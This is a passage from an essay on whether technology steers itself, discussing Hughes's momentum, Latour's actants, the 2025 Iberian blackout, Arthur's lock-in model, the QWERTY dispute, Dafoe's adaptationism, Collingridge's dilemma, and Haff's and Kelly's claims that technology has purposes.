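Samuel Insull, who ran the Chicago utility, pursued such customers with low rates, and he signed up streetcar companies as well as factories. This is reverse adaptation with a clear cause. A company that had built power stations for lamps had a reason to persuade people to want electricity for other things. Poe argued that a man was hidden inside a chess-playing machine, and here too there was a person behind the system, one who knew what he wanted and how to get it.

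In London, local authorities guarded their independence, and just before the First World War the city had more than sixty electricity suppliers working at ten different frequencies. Efficiency alone can't explain why London's system differed from Chicago's. But in 1926 Parliament set up a board to build a national grid, which suggests that politics could more easily delay a large integrated system for decades than prevent it.

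Hughes thought that established systems acquire "momentum": as they gather equipment, money, organisations and trained people, they keep developing in the same direction. In a later essay he denied that this makes them autonomous. A young system is easier to shape because few people have invested in it. In the 1890s, Tokyo's electricity company bought German generators that ran at 50 cycles a second, and Osaka's bought American ones that ran at 60. Either company could have chosen differently for the price of a few machines. Japan still has both frequencies because unifying them now would mean altering power stations and industrial equipment across half the country.

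Hughes's "momentum" is a summary of many separate commitments, unlike momentum in physics, which is a quantity with units. The term explains something only when one can list those commitments, some of which overlap with what economists call lock-in. The list also shows where pressure might work. For example, utilities had resisted connecting their networks to one another, but wartime governments pushed many of them to do so after 1914.

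### Latour on speed bumps, doors and guns

Insull acted through power stations and price lists. The French sociologist Bruno Latour thought that nearly all human action works through things in this way, and that sociologists had been wrong to leave them out of their accounts. In *On Technical Mediation* (1994), he discussed the speed bump, which slows traffic as a police officer might. Drivers who ignored a sign about students' safety now slow down to avoid damaging their suspension. Latour called this delegation, because the people who wanted slower traffic have handed the task to a concrete bump, which works even when they are absent.

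An earlier essay of his describes a door that people kept leaving open. The owners could try to discipline every visitor, or hire a porter, who might fall asleep. They could also install a hydraulic door-closer, which works all day but makes the door too heavy for small children and some old people. The device thus requires strength from anyone who passes through, whether or not its designers intended that.

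In his most famous example, Latour argued that a person and a gun change each other, so he rejected both the slogan that guns kill people and the slogan that people kill people. Someone who only wanted to hurt an enemy may kill him if a gun is within reach, and a gun in the hand is no longer the harmless object it was in a drawer. On Latour's account, the actor is the combination of person and gun, which may pursue a goal that the person didn't have before. He called anything that makes a difference to what happens an "actant". An actant needs no intentions, so a speed bump counts as one. But a speed bump is not an agent as Barandiaran and colleagues define the term, because it follows no norm of its own.

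The sociologists Harry Collins and Steven Yearley argued in *Epistemological Chicken* (1992) that an account that treats people and things alike misses what is distinctive about people, who act on intentions and understand the rules they follow. They also saw a problem of evidence, because a sociologist can ask a porter why he closed the door but must rely on engineers or make up a story to say what a mechanical door-closer contributes.

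Michel Callon and Latour replied in the same volume that they had never credited door-closers with human minds. They wanted a common vocabulary for studying how engineers divide tasks between people and things, without deciding beforehand which tasks belong to which. They accepted that people and things differ but refused to treat the differences as fixed in advance.

This argument defends actants as a method of description, but Collins and Yearley were right that intentions make a practical difference. When an ambulance approaches the school, a police officer recognises the emergency and waves it through, whereas the speed bump slows it like any other vehicle. The bump cannot change what it does, and only the council can answer a complaint about it. Latour's examples show how human purposes go on having effects after the people have left, sometimes with results those people didn't want,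 but they don't show that the things have acquired purposes.

### Infrastructure that people notice only when it fails

People rarely notice the things they have delegated the most to. In *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (1996), Susan Leigh Star and Karen Ruhleder studied a computer system for biologists who worked on a nematode worm. The designers had consulted the biologists carefully, but many laboratories struggled with the computers the system required and turned to simpler tools on the internet.

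Star and Ruhleder concluded that infrastructure is a relation between a system and the people who use it. A cook takes water pipes for granted, while a plumber works on them. They listed several features of infrastructure, including that it builds on what people have already installed, that newcomers learn it as they join a group, and that it becomes visible when it breaks, for which they gave the example of a power blackout. The fact that working infrastructure goes unnoticed helps explain drift, since people seldom debate arrangements they don't notice. But somebody usually does notice, and one would expect the engineers in an electricity control room to see the whole grid.

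### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Traffic lights, mobile networks and card terminals stopped working, according to Digi24's *Autoritatea spaniolă pentru concurenţă, primele concluzii în legătură cu pana de curent*. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators investigated for ten months. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, called the outage the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage.

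The mechanism depends on reactive power, the part of an alternating current that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Spanish rules required wind and solar plants to absorb it in a fixed proportion to their output. If a solar plant producing 500 MW absorbs 100 units, it absorbs 50 when its output drops to 250 MW. The voltage then rises, even though the plant is operating as configured.

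Half an hour before the collapse, power began to oscillate across the European network. Operators in Spain and France reduced exports and reconnected lines, which calmed the oscillations but raised the voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes what happened next.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages start to rise, and large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
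| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with the loss of 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–18 | Wind and solar plants in several regions disconnect, with the loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France fails |

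When a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the others and caused more of them to disconnect. Three groups of disconnections removed 2,010 MW in about 21 seconds.

The operators had a clear and attainable goal, to keep the voltage within limits, but they lacked the other things that Chin and colleagues require for control. Their control loop was too slow because staff had to switch on the shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. According to ENTSO-E, only about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, partly because operators had switched some off when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. From the control room, they also couldn't see most of the small rooftop solar systems, many of which shut down as the voltage rose.

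The grid also lacked requisite variety. EPRG (2026), the energy policy research group at Cambridge, counted only ten conventional plants that could adjust to changing voltage, few of them in the south. The emergency plans called for cutting off some consumers if frequency fell, but included no response to a rapid rise in voltage. Finally, the parts of the system were not all set up to serve the goal of the whole. Power stations disconnect to protect their own equipment, and some were set to do so at a lower voltage than the rules allowed. Spain let its main grid run at up to 435 kilovolts, which was also the highest voltage at which some plants had to stay connected, so there was no margin.

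The blackout is therefore good evidence that people lost control of how the grid operated, but not of how it develops. The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the collapse. The panel recommended automatic reactors, a narrower voltage range and renewable plants that respond to voltage. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* says operators could already deploy these solutions. Regulators wrote the rule about fixed proportions and can rewrite it. Correction may still be slow, because the recommendations are voluntary and, as Power Magazine notes, the causes closely resembled those of a 2024 incident in south-eastern Europe.

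Nearly all the recommendations would add equipment, monitoring or training to the grid rather than reduce people's dependence on it. A defender of Winner could argue that this is what we should expect from the technological imperative. But a failure that lasted less than 90 seconds is not evidence of whether Spain could have chosen to depend less on electricity over the previous century.

### The problem of many hands

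The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called it "the problem of many hands" when so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Blaming whoever is at the top may punish someone who knew nothing about it, and blaming the whole organisation lets every member off lightly. Thompson argued that individuals remain responsible for what they contributed, unless they acted under compulsion or in ignorance that was not their fault.

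Many organisations were involved in the Spanish blackout. The expert panel found no single cause and had no mandate to assign liability. It also struggled to reconstruct events because several Spanish distributors and generating companies had not supplied good data (Modern Power Systems, *Six months after the Iberian blackout*). The power companies say that the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, knew about the voltage problems, while Red Eléctrica blames power stations that it says broke the rules (El Món, *La CNMC sanciona a Naturgy, Iberdrola, Endesa y Repsol por el apagón*). The oil companies Repsol and Moeve announced claims of €175 million and €50 million respectively, but claimants had trouble working out whom to sue (González 2026, *Spain's competition watchdog opens nearly 100 sanctioning proceedings over 2025 blackout*).

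*Vectoral Agents* (Markelj and Celis Bueno, 2025) criticizes legal institutions for still holding individuals responsible for outcomes that people, machines and natural forces produce together. By contrast, when Spain's energy regulator opened cases against Red Eléctrica and the main power companies in April 2026, it said that the cases do not attribute the blackout to any of them. It is pursuing each firm for its own breaches of the rules, some of which had lasted a long time.

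This is close to Thompson's answer, though applied to firms. A company that set its protection wrongly can be at fault for that even if the grid would have collapsed anyway. The penalties may look small beside the damage. According to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026), the most serious breaches can bring fines of up to €60 million, but the first fines the regulator prepared, in December 2026, were for minor infringements, which are capped at €600,000. Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) had reported in October that the regulator had left the case against Red Eléctrica until last.

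## How competition and increasing returns steer technology without a planner

Ellul thought that the pursuit of efficiency drives technology forward. Several economists and political scientists have explained its direction without assuming a force called technique behind people's choices. In their accounts, people and firms choose whatever suits them, and each choice changes what will suit the next person. The effects build up, and nobody has to plan the result.

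### A race between two technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur based his account on increasing returns, meaning that each adoption of a technology makes it more rewarding for the next adopter. This can happen because makers improve a machine as they learn how it fails in use, or because users connect with one another. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway, which gets more value from a track gauge when more of its neighbours use the same one. Other technologies have diminishing returns, such as hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as builders run out of good sites for dams.

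In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur modelled a contest between two new technologies that are both better than an old one. According to IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued this working paper, his idea was so unorthodox that the paper went through 14 rewrites over six years. A journal published it as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

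Suppose that everyone drives a horse and cart, and that petrol cars and steam cars have just come on sale. The carts wear out one at a time, and each owner must then buy one kind of car and keep it. Country drivers have a natural preference for petrol, and town drivers for steam. Before anyone has bought a car, a country driver would get a payoff of 10 from petrol and 8 from steam, and a town driver the reverse. Every past sale of a given kind of car adds 0.5 to its payoff for the next buyer, whoever that is. (The tastes and numbers are invented.)

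If people have already bought p petrol cars and s steam cars, the next buyer faces these payoffs:

| | Petrol | Steam |
|---|---|---|
| Country driver | 10 + 0.5p | 8 + 0.5s |
| Town driver | 8 + 0.5p | 10 + 0.5s |

A town driver does better with petrol when 8 + 0.5p is greater than 10 + 0.5s, that is, when p − s is greater than 4. At a lead of exactly 4 the two cars are equally good for her, and we can assume she buys steam, her natural preference. At a lead of 5 she buys petrol. If petrol has sold 15 cars and steam 10, for example, petrol gives her 15.5 and steam 15. Country drivers wanted petrol anyway, so the market has now locked in to petrol: everyone buys it, and its lead can only grow. By the same reasoning, the market locks in to steam once steam leads by 5.

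Until then, each country driver raises petrol's lead by one and each town driver lowers it by one. Arthur assumed that the next buyer is equally likely to be of either type, so the lead follows a random walk, like the winnings of a gambler who bets on coin tosses. The two technologies start level and need the same lead to win, so each wins with probability one half.

The average length of the race also follows from these assumptions. Let T(d) be the average number of further buyers before lock-in when petrol leads by d. The next buyer moves the lead up or down by one with equal probability, so

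T(d) = 1 + ½T(d + 1) + ½T(d − 1)

and T is zero at leads of 5 and −5, where the race is over. The solution is T(d) = 25 − d², as one can check by substituting it into the equation. From a level start, the market therefore locks in after 25 buyers on average. One race in sixteen ends after only five, because the first five buyers happen to be of the same type.

Tastes affect the odds but don't settle the winner. If petrol were worth 12 to a country driver at the start instead of 10, country drivers would keep choosing petrol until steam led by 9, and petrol would win nine races in fourteen. The order in which the carts wear out decides which one wins a given race. Arthur called such things "historical small events", meaning events too minor for an observer to know about, though they could have ordinary causes.

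With diminishing returns, drivers instead move towards whichever car has sold less, so the lead stays small and the market splits evenly in the long run, whatever order the buyers arrive in.

Increasing returns can also lead sensible people to a poor result. Suppose that all drivers are alike, that a petrol car is worth 10 plus 0.1 for each past buyer of petrol cars, and that a steam car is worth 8 plus 0.5 for each past buyer of steam cars. Every driver makes the best choice available at the time by buying petrol, because steam has no past buyers and its value stays at 8. After 20 sales, a petrol car is worth 12 to the next buyer. If those 20 people had bought steam cars, a steam car would be worth 18 to her.

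A small subsidy won't correct this once the lead is large. In the original example, when petrol leads by 100, a town driver would need a subsidy of more than 48 before steam was worth buying. Arthur added that governments can't easily keep two such technologies in balance, because a small subsidy to the loser does nothing and a large one drives out the winner.

The model makes three strong assumptions. The first is that payoffs rise without limit. Arthur acknowledged that if they level off, the two technologies may share the market. The second is that buyers don't look ahead, though Arthur argued in his 1989 article that rational expectations about later buyers can make lock-in worse. The third is that nobody owns either technology, so nobody can do what Samuel Insull did in Chicago and cut its price to get ahead. The model therefore shows that a market can acquire a direction without a planner,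 but not that any real market has done so.

Arthur suggested that petrol cars gained a small lead over steam cars between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better, and that manufacturers such as Ransom Olds then magnified it. He cited a 1970 NASA study that concluded a steam car engine need not weigh more or cost more in fuel than a petrol engine. But a design study from 1970 is weak evidence of what steam cars would have become, and Marletto's review attributes the rise of the petrol car to deliberate action by firms.

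### The QWERTY dispute

The standard example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard, whose history the economic historian Paul David tells in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his machine by trial and error because the arms that carried the letters jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. The gunmaker Remington took over production in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout. At the beginning of the 1880s, the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 of these machines. Some rival typewriters had no such arms, so they did not need Sholes's arrangement. The "Ideal" keyboard put DHIATENSOR in its home row, ten letters that can spell more than 70 per cent of English words.

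Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well. David traced this to touch typing. It appeared in the late 1880s, and its pioneers adapted it to Remington's keyboard. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn on the machines that offices had. QWERTY became cheaper and more convenient for both as it spread. Makers could change their keys cheaply, but typists could not easily relearn, so the makers adapted their machines to the typists. David wrote that this larger system of machines, typists and typing schools was "nobody's design". He rejected the idea that the buyers were bound by custom or victims of a conspiracy.

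David also claimed that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". August Dvorak had patented another layout in the 1930s, and its users held most of the world's typing speed records. David reported that Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that typists who retrained on it would repay the cost within ten days of full-time work.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this claim in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior and concluded that it was about as good as any alternative. They retold the case in *Typing Errors* (1996), an article in *Reason* that describes how they tracked down the Navy report in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse, the headquarters of an organisation that promotes Dvorak's keyboard.

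In the Navy study, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak machines for 83 hours, and their average speed rose from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 per cent. Another 18 typists retrained on QWERTY and gained only 28 per cent. But the Navy compared the Dvorak group's first and last test scores, while for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. The Navy didn't explain in its report how it chose either group. According to a professor they cite, Dvorak ran the experiment himself, and he owned the patent.

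These are good reasons to disregard the Navy's figures, but they don't show that the keyboards are equally fast. In *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, West (1998) measured the difference directly. Eight experienced QWERTY typists typed common pairs of letters on both keyboards and were 4 per cent faster on Dvorak's. If a typist needed 83 hours to retrain, as in the Navy study, she would need more than 2,100 hours of typing to make up that time, so it would make sense for her to stay with QWERTY even if a beginner would do slightly better with Dvorak. Computers have removed the other obstacle, the shortage of suitable machines. David mentioned an Apple computer with a switch that changed the layout instantly, but he doubted that many people would use it. Dvorak's small advantage explains their indifference at least as well as lock-in does.

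Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for lock-in to an inferior product in laboratory markets in 2009 and, according to *Battle of the Keys* (2021), found no cases of it. But decades of typing lessons are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. *Separating Myth from Probability* (Kay, 2011) tested claims about QWERTY's origins with probability theory and simple search experiments, and the results strongly supported David's arguments. In *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (2013), Kay found that QWERTY and its foreign variants such as AZERTY were highly efficient solutions to the problems of their time, but a layout that solves the problem of jamming typebars can stay in use after typebars are gone.

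Liebowitz and Margolis seem to be right that QWERTY is poor evidence of a costly mistake by the market. But lock-in doesn't depend on a mistake. Arthur's first example was an island where drivers start with no rule about which side of the road to use. By chance, more drivers use one side, and soon everyone does. Neither side is better, yet no driver can change the custom alone. A government can, as Sweden's did when it moved all traffic from left to right one morning in 1967.

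### Technologies as combinations of earlier ones

Arthur's lock-in model begins with two technologies that already exist. In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), he tried to explain where new ones come from. He argued that every technology is a combination of parts, that the parts are themselves technologies, and that each of them uses some natural effect for a purpose. A jet engine, for example, combines a compressor, a combustion chamber and a turbine, and the compressor consists of blades, a shaft and bearings. Once engineers have a working jet engine, they can use it as a part of something else, such as an airliner or a power station.

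Ellul had also said that techniques combine, but he gave no good reason why useful combinations should appear among so many useless ones. Arthur answered that people keep the combinations that meet a need and build on those. He and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak tested this in a simulation published in 2006. The program started with one simple logic circuit, joined circuits together at random, and kept any that performed a task on a list of needs. It eventually produced complicated circuits, including one that adds eight-digit binary numbers. A random search would have had practically no chance of finding that circuit directly. The program reached it through simpler circuits that were useful on their own, and when Arthur and Polak removed the intermediate needs from the list, it failed to produce the complicated circuits.

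New technologies also create needs, as in Winner's technological imperative, and each need gives inventors something to work on. Arthur concluded that technology builds itself out of itself, but he meant it the way a coral reef builds itself out of the activity of small organisms. Inventors combine existing technologies, and customers decide which of the results to keep.

The simulation shows that gradual combination can work, but Arthur and Polak wrote the list of needs themselves. In an economy, that list depends on what people want and can pay for, so the theory explains how a society gets from one invention to the next better than it explains the direction it takes. Arthur had earlier been cautious about general laws of invention. *The structure of invention* (2007) notes that the process varies greatly from one historical case to another.

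### When rivals adopt what neither wants

The drivers in Arthur's model gain when other people buy the same car. Competitors often lose when a rival adopts a technology, and that loss can spread the technology just as effectively.

Suppose two trading firms share $20 million a year in profits from trading stocks a moment before other people do. A supplier offers a faster data link for $3 million a year. If neither firm buys it, each makes $10 million. If only one buys it, that firm can take $16 million of the profits. It keeps $13 million after paying for the link, and its rival makes $4 million. If both buy it, neither is faster, so they split the profits equally and each makes $7 million after paying for its link.

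| First firm's profit, second firm's profit ($ million) | Second firm declines | Second firm buys |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm declines** | 10, 10 | 4, 13 |
| **First firm buys** | 13, 4 | 7, 7 |

If its rival declines, the first firm makes 13 by buying and 10 by declining. If its rival buys, it makes 7 by buying and 4 by declining. Each firm makes more by buying whatever the other does, although both would make more if neither bought. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and people have described races between AI developers in the same terms. Something similar happened in finance after 2010, when Spread Networks opened a straighter cable between Chicago and New Jersey for high-speed traders. Within a few years, microwave links were faster, and the traders had to pay again.

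An agreement between the two firms is harder to keep than an agreement to change keyboards. Once all typists and offices have moved to a new keyboard, nobody has a reason to move back, but each trading firm gains $3 million by secretly breaking a promise not to buy the link. A regulator could stop the race with a fine of more than $3 million. The firms might also restrain themselves if they expect to compete for a long time. A firm that cheats gains $3 million this year but loses $3 million in every later year, because its rival buys the link too. Ignoring interest, cheating doesn't pay if there is always at least an even chance of another year's business. But this works only if each firm can find out what the other has bought.

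The result depends on the numbers. If the link cost $7 million, neither firm would want it. A race that firms regret also isn't necessarily bad for everyone else. Two bakeries that buy expensive ovens to undercut each other may both end up poorer, while their customers get cheaper bread.

### Competition between societies

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe applied similar reasoning to whole societies and called the mechanism military–economic adaptationism. Societies differ in the technologies they use and in how they organise themselves around them. Those that adopt more powerful technologies can conquer or outproduce their neighbours, and some neighbours copy the adopters to avoid this. Eventually, most surviving societies have the technologies, whether or not their members would have preferred a world without them.

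Dafoe's account gives a simpler explanation of some of Ellul's examples, such as the government that answers hostile propaganda with its own. On this account, the government does so because an enemy would take advantage of its restraint, so the pressure to respond would end if the enemy disappeared.

Dafoe argued that determinists and their critics can both be right under different conditions, the most prominent being the scale of analysis. Suppose that in each decade a tenth of the states that reject some weapon lose a war or change their minds. A historian who studies one decade will find that nine out of ten of these states kept to their decision, and may reasonably focus on their politics and values. After two centuries, only about one in eight of the original states will still be without the weapon. Someone who compares the beginning and end of that period may think the outcome was inevitable.

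Other conditions matter besides scale. The technology has to give an advantage that outweighs its drawbacks, and rivals have to be close enough to exploit a society that lacks it. Societies must also copy or conquer one another faster than new ones give the technology up, and there must be no authority or agreement strong enough to restrain them. Japan's rulers could control gun-making tightly during more than two centuries of internal peace and little foreign contact. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japanese leaders rushed to acquire modern weapons. One case can't establish the theory, but this one fits it well, because the pressure to adopt better weapons returned when foreign rivals did.

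Even when all these conditions hold, competition leaves much about a technology undetermined. A country without electricity would have been at a serious disadvantage in the twentieth century, but no rival forced Tokyo and Osaka to choose their frequencies. Competition may therefore explain why nearly every country has a technology without explaining the form it takes or who benefits from it. A technology's power is also hard to measure except by seeing who wins. If "powerful" just means "what the winners used", the theory can't be proven wrong. To test it, one would have to judge a technology's advantage beforehand, for instance from its range or cost, and then see whether societies that refused it did worse.

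### Collingridge's dilemma

It is difficult to intervene early, before a technology locks in or spreads through competition. David Collingridge explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harm, people have to know about the harm while they can still change the technology, and Collingridge thought this rarely happens. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is clear, change has become expensive and slow.

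*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that people know little about a new technology's effects early on because the technology is still changing and its effects become evident only as people build it, sell it widely and fit it into their social and economic lives. The same steps make the technology hard to remove, as Hughes's idea of momentum suggests.

In Arthur's model, a market can lock in to a technology before its harms are likely to show. If petrol cars harm one user in a thousand, the market locks in after about 25 sales, when the chance that anyone has been harmed is at most 2.5 per cent. It takes about 3,000 users to give a 95 per cent chance of at least one case. If petrol won by 15 sales to 10 and sold every car after that, a town driver would need a subsidy of nearly 1,500 to choose steam by the time petrol had 3,000 users, compared with just over 0.5 at lock-in. The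 1,500 is far too high for real markets, where payoffs level off long before this, but the cost of changing course still rises while people wait for evidence.

The dilemma is a tendency with exceptions. Public health experts in the United States warned about leaded petrol in the mid-1920s, only a few years after it went on sale, and companies sold it anyway. The problem was less a lack of warning than an unwillingness to act on it. Change was also still possible later. One country after another banned the fuel, and Algeria, the last to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021, after people had been breathing the lead for nearly a century.

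Collingridge still thought people should try to control technology. Since they can't foresee most harms, he advised them to choose technologies they can correct cheaply if problems appear. A town that gets its electricity from several small plants can close one more easily than a town that has spent fifteen years building a single large one. This advice is sensible, but a firm or country that keeps its options open may lose to a rival that commits early, as the trading firms illustrate. Competition can therefore reduce the flexibility that makes correction possible.

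### Selection without purpose

Dafoe's mechanism selects societies with powerful technology, but that may not mean that producing powerful technology is the purpose of the process. Biologists do say that the heart is for pumping blood, because hearts that pumped well helped animals survive, and some writers argue similarly about the functions of technology.

The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated selection with a toy, a tube with several levels whose holes get smaller from top to bottom. When a child shakes it, only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and these all happen to be green. Sober said that the toy selects for small size, because size determines which balls fall through, and that there is selection of green balls as a result. The toy has no goal. In the same way, war may select for states with strong industries, with selection of smoky cities as a result, even though the states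 weren't competing to produce smoke.

The market in Arthur's model has no purpose either. If petrol cars lead steam cars by 15 sales to 10 and someone gives away 11 steam cars, steam leads by 6 and every later buyer chooses steam. Each buyer wants only a good car, and nothing in the market works to restore petrol's lead.

Dafoe's case is harder because the outcome can survive interference. If one state gives up a weapon, a neighbour may conquer it and bring the weapon back, much as a thermostat turns the heating on when someone opens a window. But a thermostat responds to the temperature it regulates, while the conquering state responds to a neighbour's weakness and may not know or care how many states have the weapon. If all states made a lasting peace and gave the weapon up, nothing would be left to detect the change and reverse it. Competition among societies therefore fails Barandiaran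 and colleagues' third condition for an agent, because it doesn't regulate itself by any norm of its own.

The drivers want transport, the trading firms want profits, and the governments want security. Those purposes, and the way each decision changes the next person's options, are enough to explain the results without treating the technology as an agent. Both trading firms would have paid to avoid the result they got.

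## Haff and Kelly on whether technology as a whole has a purpose

Arthur and Dafoe explained the direction of technology by the purposes of many separate people, firms and governments. Peter Haff and Kevin Kelly thought that technology as a whole also has something like a purpose. Haff, a geologist and civil engineer at Duke University, called this whole the technosphere and wrote in *Technosphere* (2023) that it "possesses agency". Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, called it the technium and wrote a book about what it wants. Neither claimed that it was conscious.

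### Haff's technosphere

The technosphere consists of the world's people and their artefacts, linked into one network. Haff counts farm animals, soils, transistors, legal treatises, works of art, armies and nation states among its contents. When Erich Hörl interviewed Haff before an audience in Berlin, Haff added the bottles of water on the table. Roden's "wide human" includes nearly the same things.

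Haff took the word "sphere" from geologists, who divide the Earth's surface into air, water, rock and living matter. According to Mendes's *Does the Sustainability of the Anthropocene Technosphere Imply an Existential Risk* (2021), Haff thought these older spheres share five properties. They extend over the whole planet, take material from other spheres, leave those spheres working, recycle their waste, and are autonomous. He found all five in technology, although it recycles badly.

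Haff called the technosphere undesigned because people planned only pieces of it, and those pieces then promoted one another's growth. By "autonomous" he meant largely beyond human control, as the atmosphere is. Drawing on Ashby's work, he argued that the technosphere has kept running for years although nobody understands how it works as a whole, so it can probably behave in more ways than its supposed controllers know about or could regulate. This argument about control would apply equally well to something with no purposes.

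Jürgen Renn, a historian of science, explains in *Metamorphosis of the technosphere* that Haff imitated a method from statistical physics. A traffic engineer using this method counts the cars on each kilometre of road and ignores the individual drivers. This is a good way to predict congestion, but a description that leaves out people's reasons can't show that those reasons make no difference.

### The six rules

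Haff set out six rules in *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene* (2014) for how people and large technological systems affect each other.

| Rule | Haff's claim | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccessibility | Large parts of the technosphere cannot directly influence their human parts | A national railway has no way to stop a passenger except through a guard or a ticket barrier |
| Impotence | Most people cannot significantly influence large technological systems | A customer who cancels her phone contract doesn't change where the company puts its masts |
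| Control | A person cannot control a technological system that has more behaviours than the person has | One caretaker can run the boiler in a block of flats but can't run a city's heating by hand |
| Reciprocity | A person can interact directly only with systems of roughly human size | A man can tap his phone, but not a single transistor inside it or the whole network |
| Performance | Most people must do some work that keeps the technosphere running | A householder pays the electricity bill and fixes the router |
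| Provision | The technosphere must provide surroundings in which most people can survive and function | A nurse can work nights because the city has clean water, food shops and a bus at five in the morning |

Most of these rules are sensible generalisations with exceptions. For example, Mendes notes under the rule of impotence that a few saboteurs can black out a region.

The rule of control is more doubtful. A captain controls a navy ship, although the ship and its crew can do far more things than one person can. Haff wrote that the technosphere is not "a giant version of a navy ship", and Mendes explains that people can control a complex system only if its designers have fitted it to the abilities of those who run it. But if so, the captain's control depends on good design and a chain of command, and counting behaviours can't show whether a person can control a system. Ashby's theorem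 doesn't require such a count either, because a regulator needs responses only to the disturbances that threaten its goal.

Haff attributed a point of view to the technosphere two years before he published his argument that it has a purpose. In discussing the rule of performance, he wrote that people too ill to work are "broken parts" from the technosphere's point of view.

### From survival to purpose

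In *Purpose in the Anthropocene* (2016), and again in 2023, Haff claimed that every system has the intrinsic purpose of ensuring its own survival. He called this the rule of agency. He wrote that this purpose is a physical property and implies neither consciousness nor intention. He told Hörl that the technosphere is "trying to survive" and does whatever is in its own best interests.

The best evidence for this is what happens after a breakdown. Technosphere Magazine's *Taking on the Technosphere* repeats Haff's observation that when part of a power grid fails, many people and machines immediately start working to fix it. After the Iberian blackout, most of Spain and Portugal had electricity again by the next morning. The engineers' having their own reasons for doing the repairs isn't a sufficient objection, because a cut finger also heals through the activity of cells that are unaware of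 the body they belong to.

A better reply is that people repair what they want to use, whether or not this helps the technosphere last. When engineers restart a coal-fired power station, they restore the electricity supply but also add to climate change, which Haff listed among the dangers that could make the technosphere fall apart. People also abandon what they no longer want, as they did with passenger airships after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937.

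Haff also relies on definitions in some places where he needs evidence. He wrote in *4.1 What is a part?* (2018) that a thing counts as part of a system if it cooperates with other parts to help sustain that system. On this definition, a power station worker stops being part of the technosphere when she goes on strike and becomes part of it again when she returns. The claim that the parts of the technosphere help it survive is then trivially true.

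The claim also covers too much. On his blog, *Being Human in the Anthropocene*, Haff defined a system as a recognisable set of parts that use up energy by moving in an organised way. In *3.5 The Rule of Provision* (2018), he planned to derive a theory of agency for every system from the feedback between performance and provision. A campfire has this feedback. Heat from the burning logs drives flammable gas out of the next log, and the gas burns and produces more heat. By Haff's rule, the fire's purpose is to survive. But nothing in the fire slows the burning when wood runs short, so it lasts only until the wood is gone. A hungry animal, by contrast, saves energy and looks for food. It regulates what it does by a norm, as Barandiaran and colleagues require of an agent.

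In this respect, Haff's technosphere is more like the fire than the animal. He expected its energy use to keep rising because, when energy is abundant, a system has more ways to increase its consumption than to hold it level. Physicists use the same kind of reasoning to explain why a gas spreads through a room, and here it explains a tendency to use more energy. Haff also thought the rise couldn't continue forever and would eventually produce harm faster than people could adapt to it. If survival were the technosphere's purpose, he would still have to explain why it regulates itself so badly.

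### Kelly's technium

Kelly claimed less than Haff, although his language was stronger. In *What Technology Wants* (2010), he used "technium" for the worldwide system of machines together with the culture, law and institutions that go with them. By its "wants" he meant tendencies and needs rather than deliberate decisions. One of his examples was a laboratory robot that looked for a wall socket when its battery ran low. He thought the technium wants what life wants, and he listed thirteen directions in which both develop, including greater efficiency, complexity, diversity, beauty and sentience.

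The robot is a poor model for the technium. Its engineers gave it a state to reach and sensors that register whether it has got there, so it can look for another socket if someone blocks one. Kelly pointed to nothing in the technium that measures diversity and acts when there is too little. Most of his "wants" are therefore tendencies like the cooling room's. He also left much to history and human choice. For instance, he thought the telephone was inevitable, but its particular form and the rules for using it were not.

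Part of Kelly's evidence is that several people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers on the telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. Such cases are good evidence that inventions depend less on individual genius than people used to think. But Bell and Gray had both been trying to send several telegraph messages along one wire, which would have been worth a lot of money to telegraph companies. They knew much the same science and hoped for the same customers, which explains the coincidence without assuming that technology wants anything.

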